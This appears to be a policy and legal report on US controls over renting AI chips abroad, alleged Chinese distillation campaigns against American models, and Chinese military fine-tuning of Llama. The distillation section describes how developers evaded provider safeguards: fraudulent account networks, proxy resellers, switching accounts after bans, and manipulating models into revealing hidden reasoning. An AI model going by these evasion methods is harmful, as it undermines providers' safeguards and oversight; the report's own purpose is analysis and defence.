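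American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* objects that the bill would probably limit AI development in the United States as well as abroad. The extent would depend on the rules BIS wrote under it. Requiring a licence for every foreign researcher who rents eight chips would be a serious burden, but requiring one only for clusters of several thousand would affect few customers.

### What the November rule covers

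Without waiting for Congress, BIS added section 744.24 to the EAR in a rule of 19 November 2026. The rule regulates renting by restricting the supply of chips to data centres. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to a Chinese-owned company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the rule to data centres "wherever located", so it covers one in Japan or Norway. The US arms embargo criterion applies to the country where the customer is based. Some early coverage, including *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), wrongly described the data centres as being in embargoed countries.

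The rule covers the AI chips listed under 3A090, the computers listed under 4A090, and related software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, which is also listed under 3A090. It also covers some products that the control list classifies mainly under other categories, such as encryption equipment, if they contain a restricted chip. Suppliers cannot use the usual exemption for foreign-made goods with a small share of American content. Morrison Foerster explains that a covered American chip remains subject to the rule when it is put into a foreign-made server.

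The rule covers any customer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This includes a Paris subsidiary of Alibaba but not a French company with Chinese engineers. The rule also covers indirect access, so an operator cannot avoid it by renting to a Singaporean reseller that it knows is buying for a Beijing laboratory.

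Whether a seller needs a licence can depend on what it knows about a data centre's customers. If a Taiwanese manufacturer sells servers with 2,000 H100s to a Japanese data centre and knows that Alibaba has reserved 1,000 of the chips, it needs a licence. It can ship without one if the data centre has no Chinese customers and there is no sign that it is seeking any. BIS expects sellers and data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. A small Chinese shareholding would not make a customer Chinese under the headquarters test, but a seller would still have to look into it.

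If the Japanese data centre signs up Alibaba six months after the delivery, the new use counts as an in-country transfer, although the chips stay in the same racks and have the same owner. The operator then needs a licence before it can provide that much computing power, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese-owned companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that plans to expand, but much less so for one that already has all the chips it needs.

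The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, which choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, on the grounds that they do not pose the same security threat. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos. But the chips that rank videos can also train language models, and an operator renting ByteDance 5,000 chips for recommendations would have to rely largely on ByteDance's description of the work to know how they were being used.

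Officials will review licence applications for rentals case by case, but BIS still refuses by default to license chip sales to Chinese-owned companies in Malaysia. Chinese companies therefore have a better chance of renting chips there than of buying them. Access to rented chips is easier to cut off, which could justify the difference.

BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, but BIS will have to answer operators' questions about it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

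### Counting to 12 million

The rule treats computing power as significant once it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across chips. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The limit is around 333 chips for Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. The H100s would fill about 95 servers and draw roughly a megawatt, which is small for a modern data centre.

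A developer can still do a good deal below the limit. DeepSeek trained V3 in about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which are as fast as H100s for these calculations. On 750 chips, the same run would take:

2,788,000 chip-hours ÷ 750 chips ≈ 3,717 hours, or about five months

DeepSeek's training run took about two months on 2,048 chips, so the threshold would slow a developer trying to repeat it but would not stop it. If the newest models need many times as much computation, training one under the threshold could take years, and the developer would be far behind by the time it finished.

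The developer could also split its use among several providers. Suppose a Beijing company wants 3,000 H100s. If one operator provides them all from one site, the total is about 47.5 million TPP, almost four times the threshold. If five unrelated operators provide 600 each, each rental is about 9.5 million TPP, so none needs a licence under the threshold, even though the company has the same number of chips.

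It is harder for an operator to stay under the threshold by splitting the chips among its own buildings, because the threshold also applies across "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data so that they work as a unit. Two linked buildings that provide 400 H100s each come to about 12.7 million together, so the operator needs a licence.

The Beijing company might try to connect the five separate rentals itself. It is debatable whether that would make them linked data centres, and each operator might not know about the other four. It would also be inefficient, because chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, and connections between cities are much slower than those inside a building. Splitting work between sites is better suited to separate tasks. For example, the company could run experiments in Thailand, answer users' requests from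 Singapore, and save its chips in China for the main training run.

Large companies would find it much harder to stay below the threshold by spreading chips among unlinked data centres. The equivalent of a million H100s would require more than 1,300 data centres. The rule is therefore better suited to restraining Alibaba than to restraining a small laboratory that needs a few thousand chips.

It is also unclear whether an operator with several Chinese customers must add together the computing power it rents to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to computing power for "an entity" when it introduces the control, but for "companies" when it discusses later changes and existing services. A data centre renting 700 H100s to each of two Beijing developers would not need a licence if BIS counts each customer separately, but would be at nearly twice the limit if BIS counts them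 together. A cautious operator would assume they count together. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as key issues for industry to raise before the comment period ends on 19 January.

### Licences for five countries

The rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if no Chinese customer will use the chips. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Exporters must file monthly reports to use the exemption for American-owned companies.

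The two requirements overlap, but either can apply without the other. In the table, the Beijing developer uses 2,000 H100s at one site, and the supplier knows about it.

| Data centre | Customer | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian companies | Yes | No |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Beijing developer | Yes | Yes |
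| American-owned, in Malaysia | Beijing developer | No, if the exporter files reports | Yes |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | Beijing developer | No | Yes |
| American-owned, in Virginia | Beijing developer | No | No |

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close the gap shown in the last row. A sale of chips to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, so the November rule does not apply to it.

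The country requirement may give BIS more useful information than the customer requirement. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, compared with $2 billion in earlier press reports. If Megaspeed had no Chinese parent, its suppliers could send chips to Singapore or Malaysia without applying for licences. Today, before shipping any chips, a supplier to a similar company would have to tell BIS where they were going and who would receive them. BIS could compare that information with the site's power supply, or ask about customers, before deciding on the licence.

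The five governments could object that a Malaysian cloud company has to wait for a licence while an American competitor in the same country does not. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS decided to abandon the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025 after protests from industry and allied governments. The new rule brings back country-based licensing for some of the same places. BIS can answer that it chose five countries with a particular risk of diversion instead of imposing a worldwide system. But smugglers can move to other countries, and the rule does not require a licence for a trading company in Manila unless the supplier has reason to suspect Chinese ownership or use.

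The Commerce Department has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict their exports to the United States, require more licences for chips or downgrade them in the export control system, and it may put the companies involved on the Entity List. These threats give Malaysia a reason to inspect its own data centres, which Malaysian officials can do far more easily than BIS can. They could also make a government reluctant to report evasion, since doing so might bring penalties.

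### Who can see a breach

Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 700 H100s to a Beijing developer, then lets it use 1,000 during a busy month. The operator's scheduling software records which account used which chips and for how long, and its invoices show the extra charge. BIS receives none of these records automatically. Because the chips have not moved, there is no new export filing, and an inspector visiting that month would find every server in the right place.

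Even the operator may not know who its customer is if an intermediary holds the account. Operators often cannot see what customers are computing, and customers can disguise the country they log in from. Usage and payment details can still provide useful signs. For example, if a consultancy with six employees keeps 1,000 chips busy day and night for two months and pays from Hong Kong, the operator has good reason to ask who is training a model. Although the operator has a financial incentive not to ask, ignoring such signs would not protect it under the EAR's definition of knowledge.

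BIS has better access to records when the operator is American. It can subpoena Oracle in the United States for contracts and usage records, even those for a data centre in Southeast Asia. To get the same records from a Malaysian operator with no American office, it would probably need help from Malaysia's government. Avellar and Grunewald's proposed audits of how much computing power each customer receives would help in both cases if the auditors could establish who owned the customers.

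Under the rule, suppliers must describe their customers when they apply for licences, and the monthly reports should show BIS which American-owned data centres are receiving chips in the five countries. BIS will learn much less about a Japanese data centre that says it has no large Chinese customers, because the rule doesn't require it to get a licence or file reports. Enforcement there depends mainly on the operator, and BIS may learn about a breach only from a rival, a former employee or the Chinese developer's own technical papers.

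### Whether past rentals were legal

BIS also used the rule to make claims about rentals before November. Morrison Foerster calls these "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments. Wiley's account supports the operators. The firm writes that before the new rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where exporting the chips would have required a licence.

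The government's argument is strongest when an operator bought chips to serve a particular Chinese customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the older rules already required a licence to transfer advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" China. If a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s because Alibaba had signed a contract to use all of them, the government could argue that the purchase was for Alibaba, regardless of who legally owned the chips. The argument is much weaker if a general cloud company bought the chips before finding a Chinese customer.

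Operators can reply that BIS said publicly in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. BIS also calls the November requirement a "new control", which would have been largely unnecessary if the old rules had already covered most rentals.

John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigated DeepSeek, welcomed the rule for closing "loopholes China has been exploiting for years" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). A loophole is usually something the law permits, but his statement was a political endorsement and does not settle whether the law permitted this practice.

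The dispute could make the February deadline less effective. To keep an existing Chinese customer, an operator has to tell BIS in its application how much computing power it has been providing. If BIS considers the past service illegal, it could use the application as evidence for a penalty, and it can generally penalise violations up to five years old. A careful lawyer might advise the operator to end the contract quietly instead of applying, in which case BIS would learn nothing about the rental. BIS could get more applications by promising not to penalise past rentals that operators disclose, while still pursuing companies that physically moved chips to China.

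### Moonshot and Zhipu

Reuters reported in November that it expected delays at Zhipu and at Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models. The rule gave existing rentals until February, so neither company had to stop using rented machines immediately, but it could still have affected their plans. From 19 November, a new shipment of chips needed a licence if it was going to a data centre that would provide either company with a large cluster. Some operators may also have turned Chinese customers away early to protect their own supply.

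To tell whether the rule delayed a particular model, an investigator would need to know how many chips the developer had planned to rent, where, and whether a provider had cancelled. The developer and the provider would have those records.

Moonshot and Zhipu could respond by renting smaller clusters, using more Chinese chips or asking providers to apply for licences. They could also try to rent in the United States, where the November rule does not apply. Zhipu's place on the Entity List would make an American provider cautious, and the US government could easily subpoena the provider's records.

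## Distillation campaigns: what can be seen through API access

Moonshot and Zhipu are also among the companies that American officials accuse of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. A Beijing developer can distil an American model by sending it questions over the internet and saving the answers, without obtaining an American chip or a copy of the model's weights. Export officials have no shipment to trace, so most of the public evidence comes from the American AI companies that supplied the answers.

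### How distillation works

The developer collects tasks, such as programming problems, and sends them through an API to the stronger model, known as the teacher. It saves the replies and throws out the bad ones, such as code that fails when run. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce the remaining replies.

The student learns to predict each token of a saved reply in turn. Training lowers a quantity called the loss:

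loss = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

If the student gives that token a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.8 lowers the loss to about 0.22. Over millions of tokens, these adjustments make the student's replies more like the teacher's.

Replies that show the teacher's reasoning are especially valuable, because the student can learn the steps as well as the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore hide or summarise much of that reasoning. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts, then train the student to earn better grades.

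The provider of the teacher model sees the accounts, payments, network addresses, requests and replies. It cannot see what a customer does with the replies, because any training takes place on the customer's machines. A company that sends 10,000 programming problems might be distilling the model or deciding whether to buy it.

### How a provider recognises a campaign

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, of running distillation campaigns against Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its reply, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 per account, which one busy programmer could produce. Anthropic could distinguish the campaigns only by looking at many accounts together. In DeepSeek's case, accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in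 identical patterns at coordinated times.

The developers generally reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access and hide where requests come from. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Banning a single account achieves little because the reseller opens another.

Anthropic linked the accounts to particular companies through network addresses and request metadata. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and found that metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

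If Anthropic read its records correctly, they are good evidence that people at these companies used Claude. They are weaker evidence that the companies trained models on the replies, since programmers also use Claude to write code and ordinary customers also switch to new models. The content of the requests is better evidence of training. People using DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which has few uses other than training a model.

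Detection also produces false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has a million business accounts, 5,000 of which belong to distillers, and that its test catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The test will flag 4,750 distiller accounts and 9,950 innocent ones, so only about a third of the flagged accounts will belong to distillers. This is why a provider needs to find links between accounts before it acts.

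### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026 the US government backed the AI companies' accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American organisations defend their networks; and the FBI. BIS was not an author, and the advisory creates no legal duties.

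The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (which BIS lists as Zhipu). They wrote that, since at least late 2024, the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok over millions of exchanges. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

Moonshot allegedly used Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model and GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. The agencies accused Alibaba of using Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models' programming and customer service, and StepFun of using Claude and GPT models to improve coding. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that Z.ai had allegedly taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

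The agencies judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of all this. In American intelligence reports, "likely" conventionally means a probability of 55% to 80%. Awareness is also a modest claim, because a government can know about a practice without ordering or paying for it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the alleged official role as tacit encouragement, not direction.

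The agencies recommended that American AI companies look for suspicious accounts and requests, such as new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and share what they find with other model providers, cloud platforms and API resellers. They also recommended that companies subtly alter the replies they send to suspected distillers, so the replies are less useful for training.

Altering replies is the riskiest of these. A start-up that opens an account and runs an automated program all night can look like a distiller, and it might receive worse answers without knowing why. A distiller is more likely to notice because, according to the agencies, the Chinese companies already check the quality of replies to detect such defences. An innocent customer whose account is blocked at least knows that something is wrong.

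### Dates and models that do not fit

The agencies published little of the evidence behind the advisory, so outsiders can test it mainly by checking its details. Version 1.0 has several problems.

According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when at most three of the twelve existed. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, so these three were released after the period the agencies gave.

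DeepSeek kept releasing updated versions of both models, including V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 in December. If the agencies meant the whole family, the later American models could have contributed, and only the end date is wrong. But the agencies also used the allegation to attack DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure, which applies to the original V3, and most of the American models they listed came out too late to affect that figure.

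Paying for the replies would hardly have changed the $5.6 million figure either. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, so a billion tokens cost about $10,000. If distillation made the figure misleading, it did so by sparing DeepSeek research that American companies had already paid for.

MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The agencies wrote that the company used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a few weeks after MiniMax released M2. MiniMax updated the model that December, so the claim could be true of the update.

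Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone may download and run. Moonshot could run it on its own machines without a fake account and without leaving a trace on OpenAI's servers. The entry may be a careless addition, but if it is correct, the agencies probably had a source besides OpenAI's records, such as a cloud company or intelligence from inside Moonshot.

The claim about Claude Fable 5 is possible, but the timing is tight. The US government restricted access to the model on 12 June 2026 and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) had recorded the accusation about Kimi K3 by 22 July. Moonshot must therefore have collected the replies before the restrictions began or in the three weeks or so after they were lifted, unless it had access while they were in force. Three weeks could be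 enough for the final stage of training, which took only about 5,000 of the 2.79 million chip-hours DeepSeek used to train V3.

Anthropic has not publicly confirmed that claim. It wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that only one distillation case had involved its Fable or Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable it described was by Zhipu.

These errors look more like mistakes in merging lists than fabrications. The advisory is therefore unreliable on which model trained which, but the errors cast less doubt on its general claim that these companies collected large numbers of replies from American models.

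### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

Anthropic published its September findings two days after the advisory. It attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gave exchange counts for five of them, totaling about 190 million. The table lists these counts beside the agencies' claims.

| Developer | Period given by the agencies | Exchanges Anthropic reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
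| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | By mid-2026 | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Accused, but no new count |
| SenseTime | Not named | Accused, but no count |
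| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Not named |

The two lists overlap but differ, so the agencies did not simply copy Anthropic's. But Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities and other AI companies, so an accusation that appears on both lists may be based on the same records.

Anthropic had already told senators in a letter of 10 June that people linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. If both counts are complete, at least 122 million more followed by the end of July:

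28.8 million ÷ 45 days ≈ 640,000 a day

122 million ÷ 56 days ≈ 2.2 million a day

Either the campaign's pace more than tripled after Anthropic reported it, or Anthropic had missed much of it at first. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another group.

Some of the September evidence is stronger than usage patterns. According to Anthropic, SenseTime staff used Claude to write their distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so Anthropic could see part of what happened to Claude's replies.

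Anthropic also reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned the replies as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

This accidentally showed Anthropic some of the people who use Chinese models. One person, who Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, believed they were asking Kimi to analyse surveillance data on a single individual from cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek relayed requests from someone working with a Russian defence agency's data, including live passwords. A BIS officer could not have learned this by inspecting a data centre. This evidence is more specific than anything US officials have published about DeepSeek's military users, but it does not show that either developer was knowingly working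 for an army.

Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. It competes with the companies it accuses and would gain if customers stopped trusting them or the US government penalised them. It also used its February post to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. These are reasons to want outside checks, though Anthropic would also face legal and commercial risks if it falsely accused named companies.

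OpenAI has made similar claims since early 2025, when it told the Financial Times that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek* reported that the two companies had blocked the accounts in autumn 2024. This was before V3 and R1 came out, whereas most of the models in the agencies' list came out after them.

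OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a newer effort, which the company first saw in July 2026, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the campaign but offered no hard evidence for the link.

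### China's answers

China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and without legal basis, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* in the state newspaper Global Times. A spokesperson said developers around the world, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to restrict Chinese companies. In July the ministry had said many American companies distilled Chinese models.

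The ministry is right that the technique is common, and the agencies agree that it can be legitimate. Authors and publishers are suing American developers for training on copyrighted work, so it is awkward for those developers to complain that others have trained on their outputs without permission. But this does not rebut the allegation that Chinese developers used false identities and stolen payment details to get those outputs.

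Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. Stan (2026) points out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry disputed none of the claims about particular companies, and that the companies had not publicly disputed them either. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Silence is weak evidence of guilt, since a company's lawyers may advise it to say nothing.

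DeepSeek had given a more specific answer a year earlier, in material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper. It said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model could have included AI-written text. A model can pick up another model's habits this way without any distillation campaign, so a Chinese chatbot that calls itself ChatGPT is poor evidence of distillation.

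### What the law can reach

A model's reply is not a controlled export just because a powerful model wrote it. BIS has long treated the use of software on a provider's server as a service, as it did with rented computing. A reply could still need a licence if it contained controlled technology, such as unpublished details of how to make a missile part. Answers to ordinary programming problems would rarely contain any.

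The government can restrict access to a model before anyone distils it. In June 2026 it briefly put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) writes that the controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models.

Contract law fits the conduct more closely. American providers' terms generally forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, and a provider can close the account of anyone who does. Collecting damages is harder because the account may be in a false name or belong to a reseller, and an American judgment is difficult to enforce in China. Alibaba is more exposed than most because it operates in the United States and is listed in New York.

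A provider can hardly argue that the replies it sells to the public are trade secrets, but it has a better claim over reasoning that it deliberately hides. American trade secret law permits reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, so the provider's case would be stronger if the developer lied to open the account.

The main federal computer crime law punishes unauthorised access. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* that people do not break it merely by misusing information they were allowed to obtain. A customer with a genuine account who trains a model on the API's replies may therefore have broken only a contract. Using stolen passwords or API keys is much easier to prosecute, and paying with stolen cards is fraud under other laws. Prosecutors would still need to show that the Chinese developer took part in the theft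 or knew about it, which is difficult if the developer bought access from a reseller.

In 2016 a federal appeals court found that a company had broken the computer crime law by continuing to access Facebook's systems after Facebook told it to stop. Alibaba's alleged move to new accounts after Anthropic banned the old ones is closer to that case than to a simple breach of terms of service.

### What companies may share

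A provider can publish totals, as Anthropic did, without identifying any user. But the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from voluntarily giving the contents of customers' messages to anyone, or customer records to the government. The law has exceptions for emergencies that threaten life and for disclosures needed to protect the provider's own rights or property.

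It is unsettled how far the Act applies to AI models. If it does apply, Anthropic has a reasonable argument for giving the FBI records of accounts that were distilling Claude. The argument is weaker for the contents of the Chengdu surveillance request, because that user's activity did not harm Anthropic. The FBI could get names, payment details and network addresses with a subpoena, and the messages with a warrant.

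The Act lets a provider share account records, but not message contents, with competitors and other private companies more freely than with the government, unless other privacy laws or the provider's own promises forbid it. Anthropic says it gives other AI companies and cloud providers technical indicators, such as network addresses, that help them recognise the same operators.

Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle to sharing information about these campaigns than companies sometimes suggest. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic would take a much greater legal risk by agreeing on prices or on which customers to refuse than by exchanging a list of fraudulent accounts.

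A 2015 law also gives companies legal protection for sharing information about cyber threats, but Congress set it to expire after ten years and has since extended it only for short periods. The law's definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Using stolen API keys would probably count as a threat, but distillation through an account opened honestly might not.

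### Screening customers by ownership

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not sell Claude, including China. It already refused customers in China, but until then a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could sign up.

Anthropic's ownership test resembles BIS's suspended affiliates rule but covers more owners. The BIS rule depends on whether a firm's owners are on the Entity List, while Anthropic's test depends on where they are based. Tencent is not on the Entity List, so a Singaporean firm that is 60% owned by Tencent would pass the BIS test and fail Anthropic's. A firm that is 49% owned by Tencent would pass both.

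The policy works best on companies that tell the truth about their owners. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of setting up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to its parent. Ownership records would help an employee reviewing that account only if they showed the connection. Anthropic now requires some suspicious customers to verify their identity, but Uren describes brokers who supply forged documents or recruit real people to pass such checks.

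The ban may still help in court, because a customer that lied to get around it cannot easily claim it had permission. But it also makes monitoring harder, because a Chinese subsidiary with an honest account gave Anthropic its real name and usage. If that subsidiary now buys through a reseller, Anthropic has to work out who it is.

### The government's response

The White House accused mostly Chinese groups of distillation in an April 2026 memo from its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The administration promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren was unimpressed that it committed only to exploring such measures. The September advisory partly fulfilled the promise to share information but imposed no penalty.

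BIS's standard for the Entity List is broad enough to cover distillation, but the agency gave other reasons when it listed Zhipu and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. A listing also does not necessarily stop distillation. Anthropic says Zhipu rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts over ten days in June 2026, almost a year and a half after BIS listed it.

Financial sanctions would hurt more. A law signed in January 2023 directs the president to penalise foreign companies responsible for significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security. To use it, officials would probably have to argue that hidden reasoning is a trade secret. They would also have to accept the countermeasures China has threatened. Concern about Beijing's reaction had reportedly already held up DeepSeek's addition to the Entity List.

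Uren doubts that Washington can do much about the resale market that supplies distillers. Students, programmers and hobbyists in China also use it, paying as much as 70% to 90% less than official prices. Some resellers keep their prices low by selling records of their customers' exchanges to model developers. A developer that buys these records does not have to send any requests to an American company, which sees only the reseller's traffic.

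### How much distillation contributes

The exchange counts measure how much Chinese developers took, not how much it improved their models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected, but its September report does not include the size of those gains.

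DeepSeek's paper on R1 compares two ways of training the same Alibaba model, which has 32 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, it solved 47.0% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. When it was instead trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, it solved 72.6%. Anthropic's count for Alibaba is almost 190 times those 800,000 examples, so the volume is large enough to matter.

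But the Alibaba model in that experiment was much smaller than R1 and learned from a far stronger teacher. A large model that is already close to the best American ones has less to learn from them. A model also has to be capable before distillation can help it much, which requires the expensive first phase of training on trillions of tokens of text. Anthropic itself writes that distilling at scale requires advanced chips. Alibaba and ByteDance also rent many chips abroad, which would be hard to explain if distillation were the core of Chinese AI development.

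The evidence suggests that distillation saves Chinese developers time and money in the later stages of training, especially for programming and reasoning. Testing the agencies' stronger claim would require comparing the same model trained with and without replies from American models, which nobody outside the companies can do.

Better defences may provide a rough substitute. Anthropic says Zhipu stopped trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills because the safeguards degraded the results, then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. If every leading provider hid its models' reasoning and Chinese progress in programming slowed while progress elsewhere continued, that would suggest distillation is more important. The chip rules that BIS introduced in November 2026 will make this harder to judge because they could also slow Chinese developers during the same period.

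## American open-weight models used abroad

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has published its Llama family of language models as open weights. Anyone with the files can run the models on their own computers, train them further and pass copies on without an account, and neither Meta nor the US government receives any record. By contrast, a company needs accounts to distil Claude, and Anthropic can close them.

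In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of the first version of LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them, but someone soon leaked them onto the internet. The article *Runaway LLaMA* discusses the leak. Meta let almost anyone download later versions.

### ChatBIT

In 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a version of Llama they adapted to answer military questions. Two of them worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body, and the other four worked at universities in Beijing.

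Outsiders learned about ChatBIT because its developers wrote about it in a Chinese journal. Reuters reported the work that November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), about five months after the journal paper appeared. Cheung (2024) published a longer study the same day, *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, which drew largely on Chinese journals and conference papers. By then the leaked weights had been circulating for about 20 months.

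The project was small. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, which has 13 billion parameters. (Reuters called the base model Llama 2, but SiliconANGLE's *Chinese researchers used Llama 13B to build chatbot optimized for military use* (2024) links Llama 2 to a separate Chinese paper.) Suppose each record contained 500 tokens and the researchers ran through the collection three times, for 150 million tokens in all. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the training would have taken:

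6 × 13 billion × 150 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

One server with eight A100s, running at a third of its maximum speed, could do that in about four hours. Meta had trained the original model on about a trillion tokens, more than 6,000 times as many.

ChatBIT's results were less impressive than some headlines suggested. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* credited it with about 90% of GPT-4's performance, a figure that actually belongs to Vicuna-13B, another Llama derivative that the researchers used for comparison. ChatBIT beat Vicuna on measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, but a model trained on military dialogues should do well on these measures whether or not it would help an intelligence officer. ChatBIT also correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory where Vicuna did not, though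 a search engine could have provided the same information. The researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

Cheung found other projects closer to combat. Researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, and their scores in a simulation rose by roughly 25% to 31%. A research institute of the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in training exercises. Both groups also described their work in papers.

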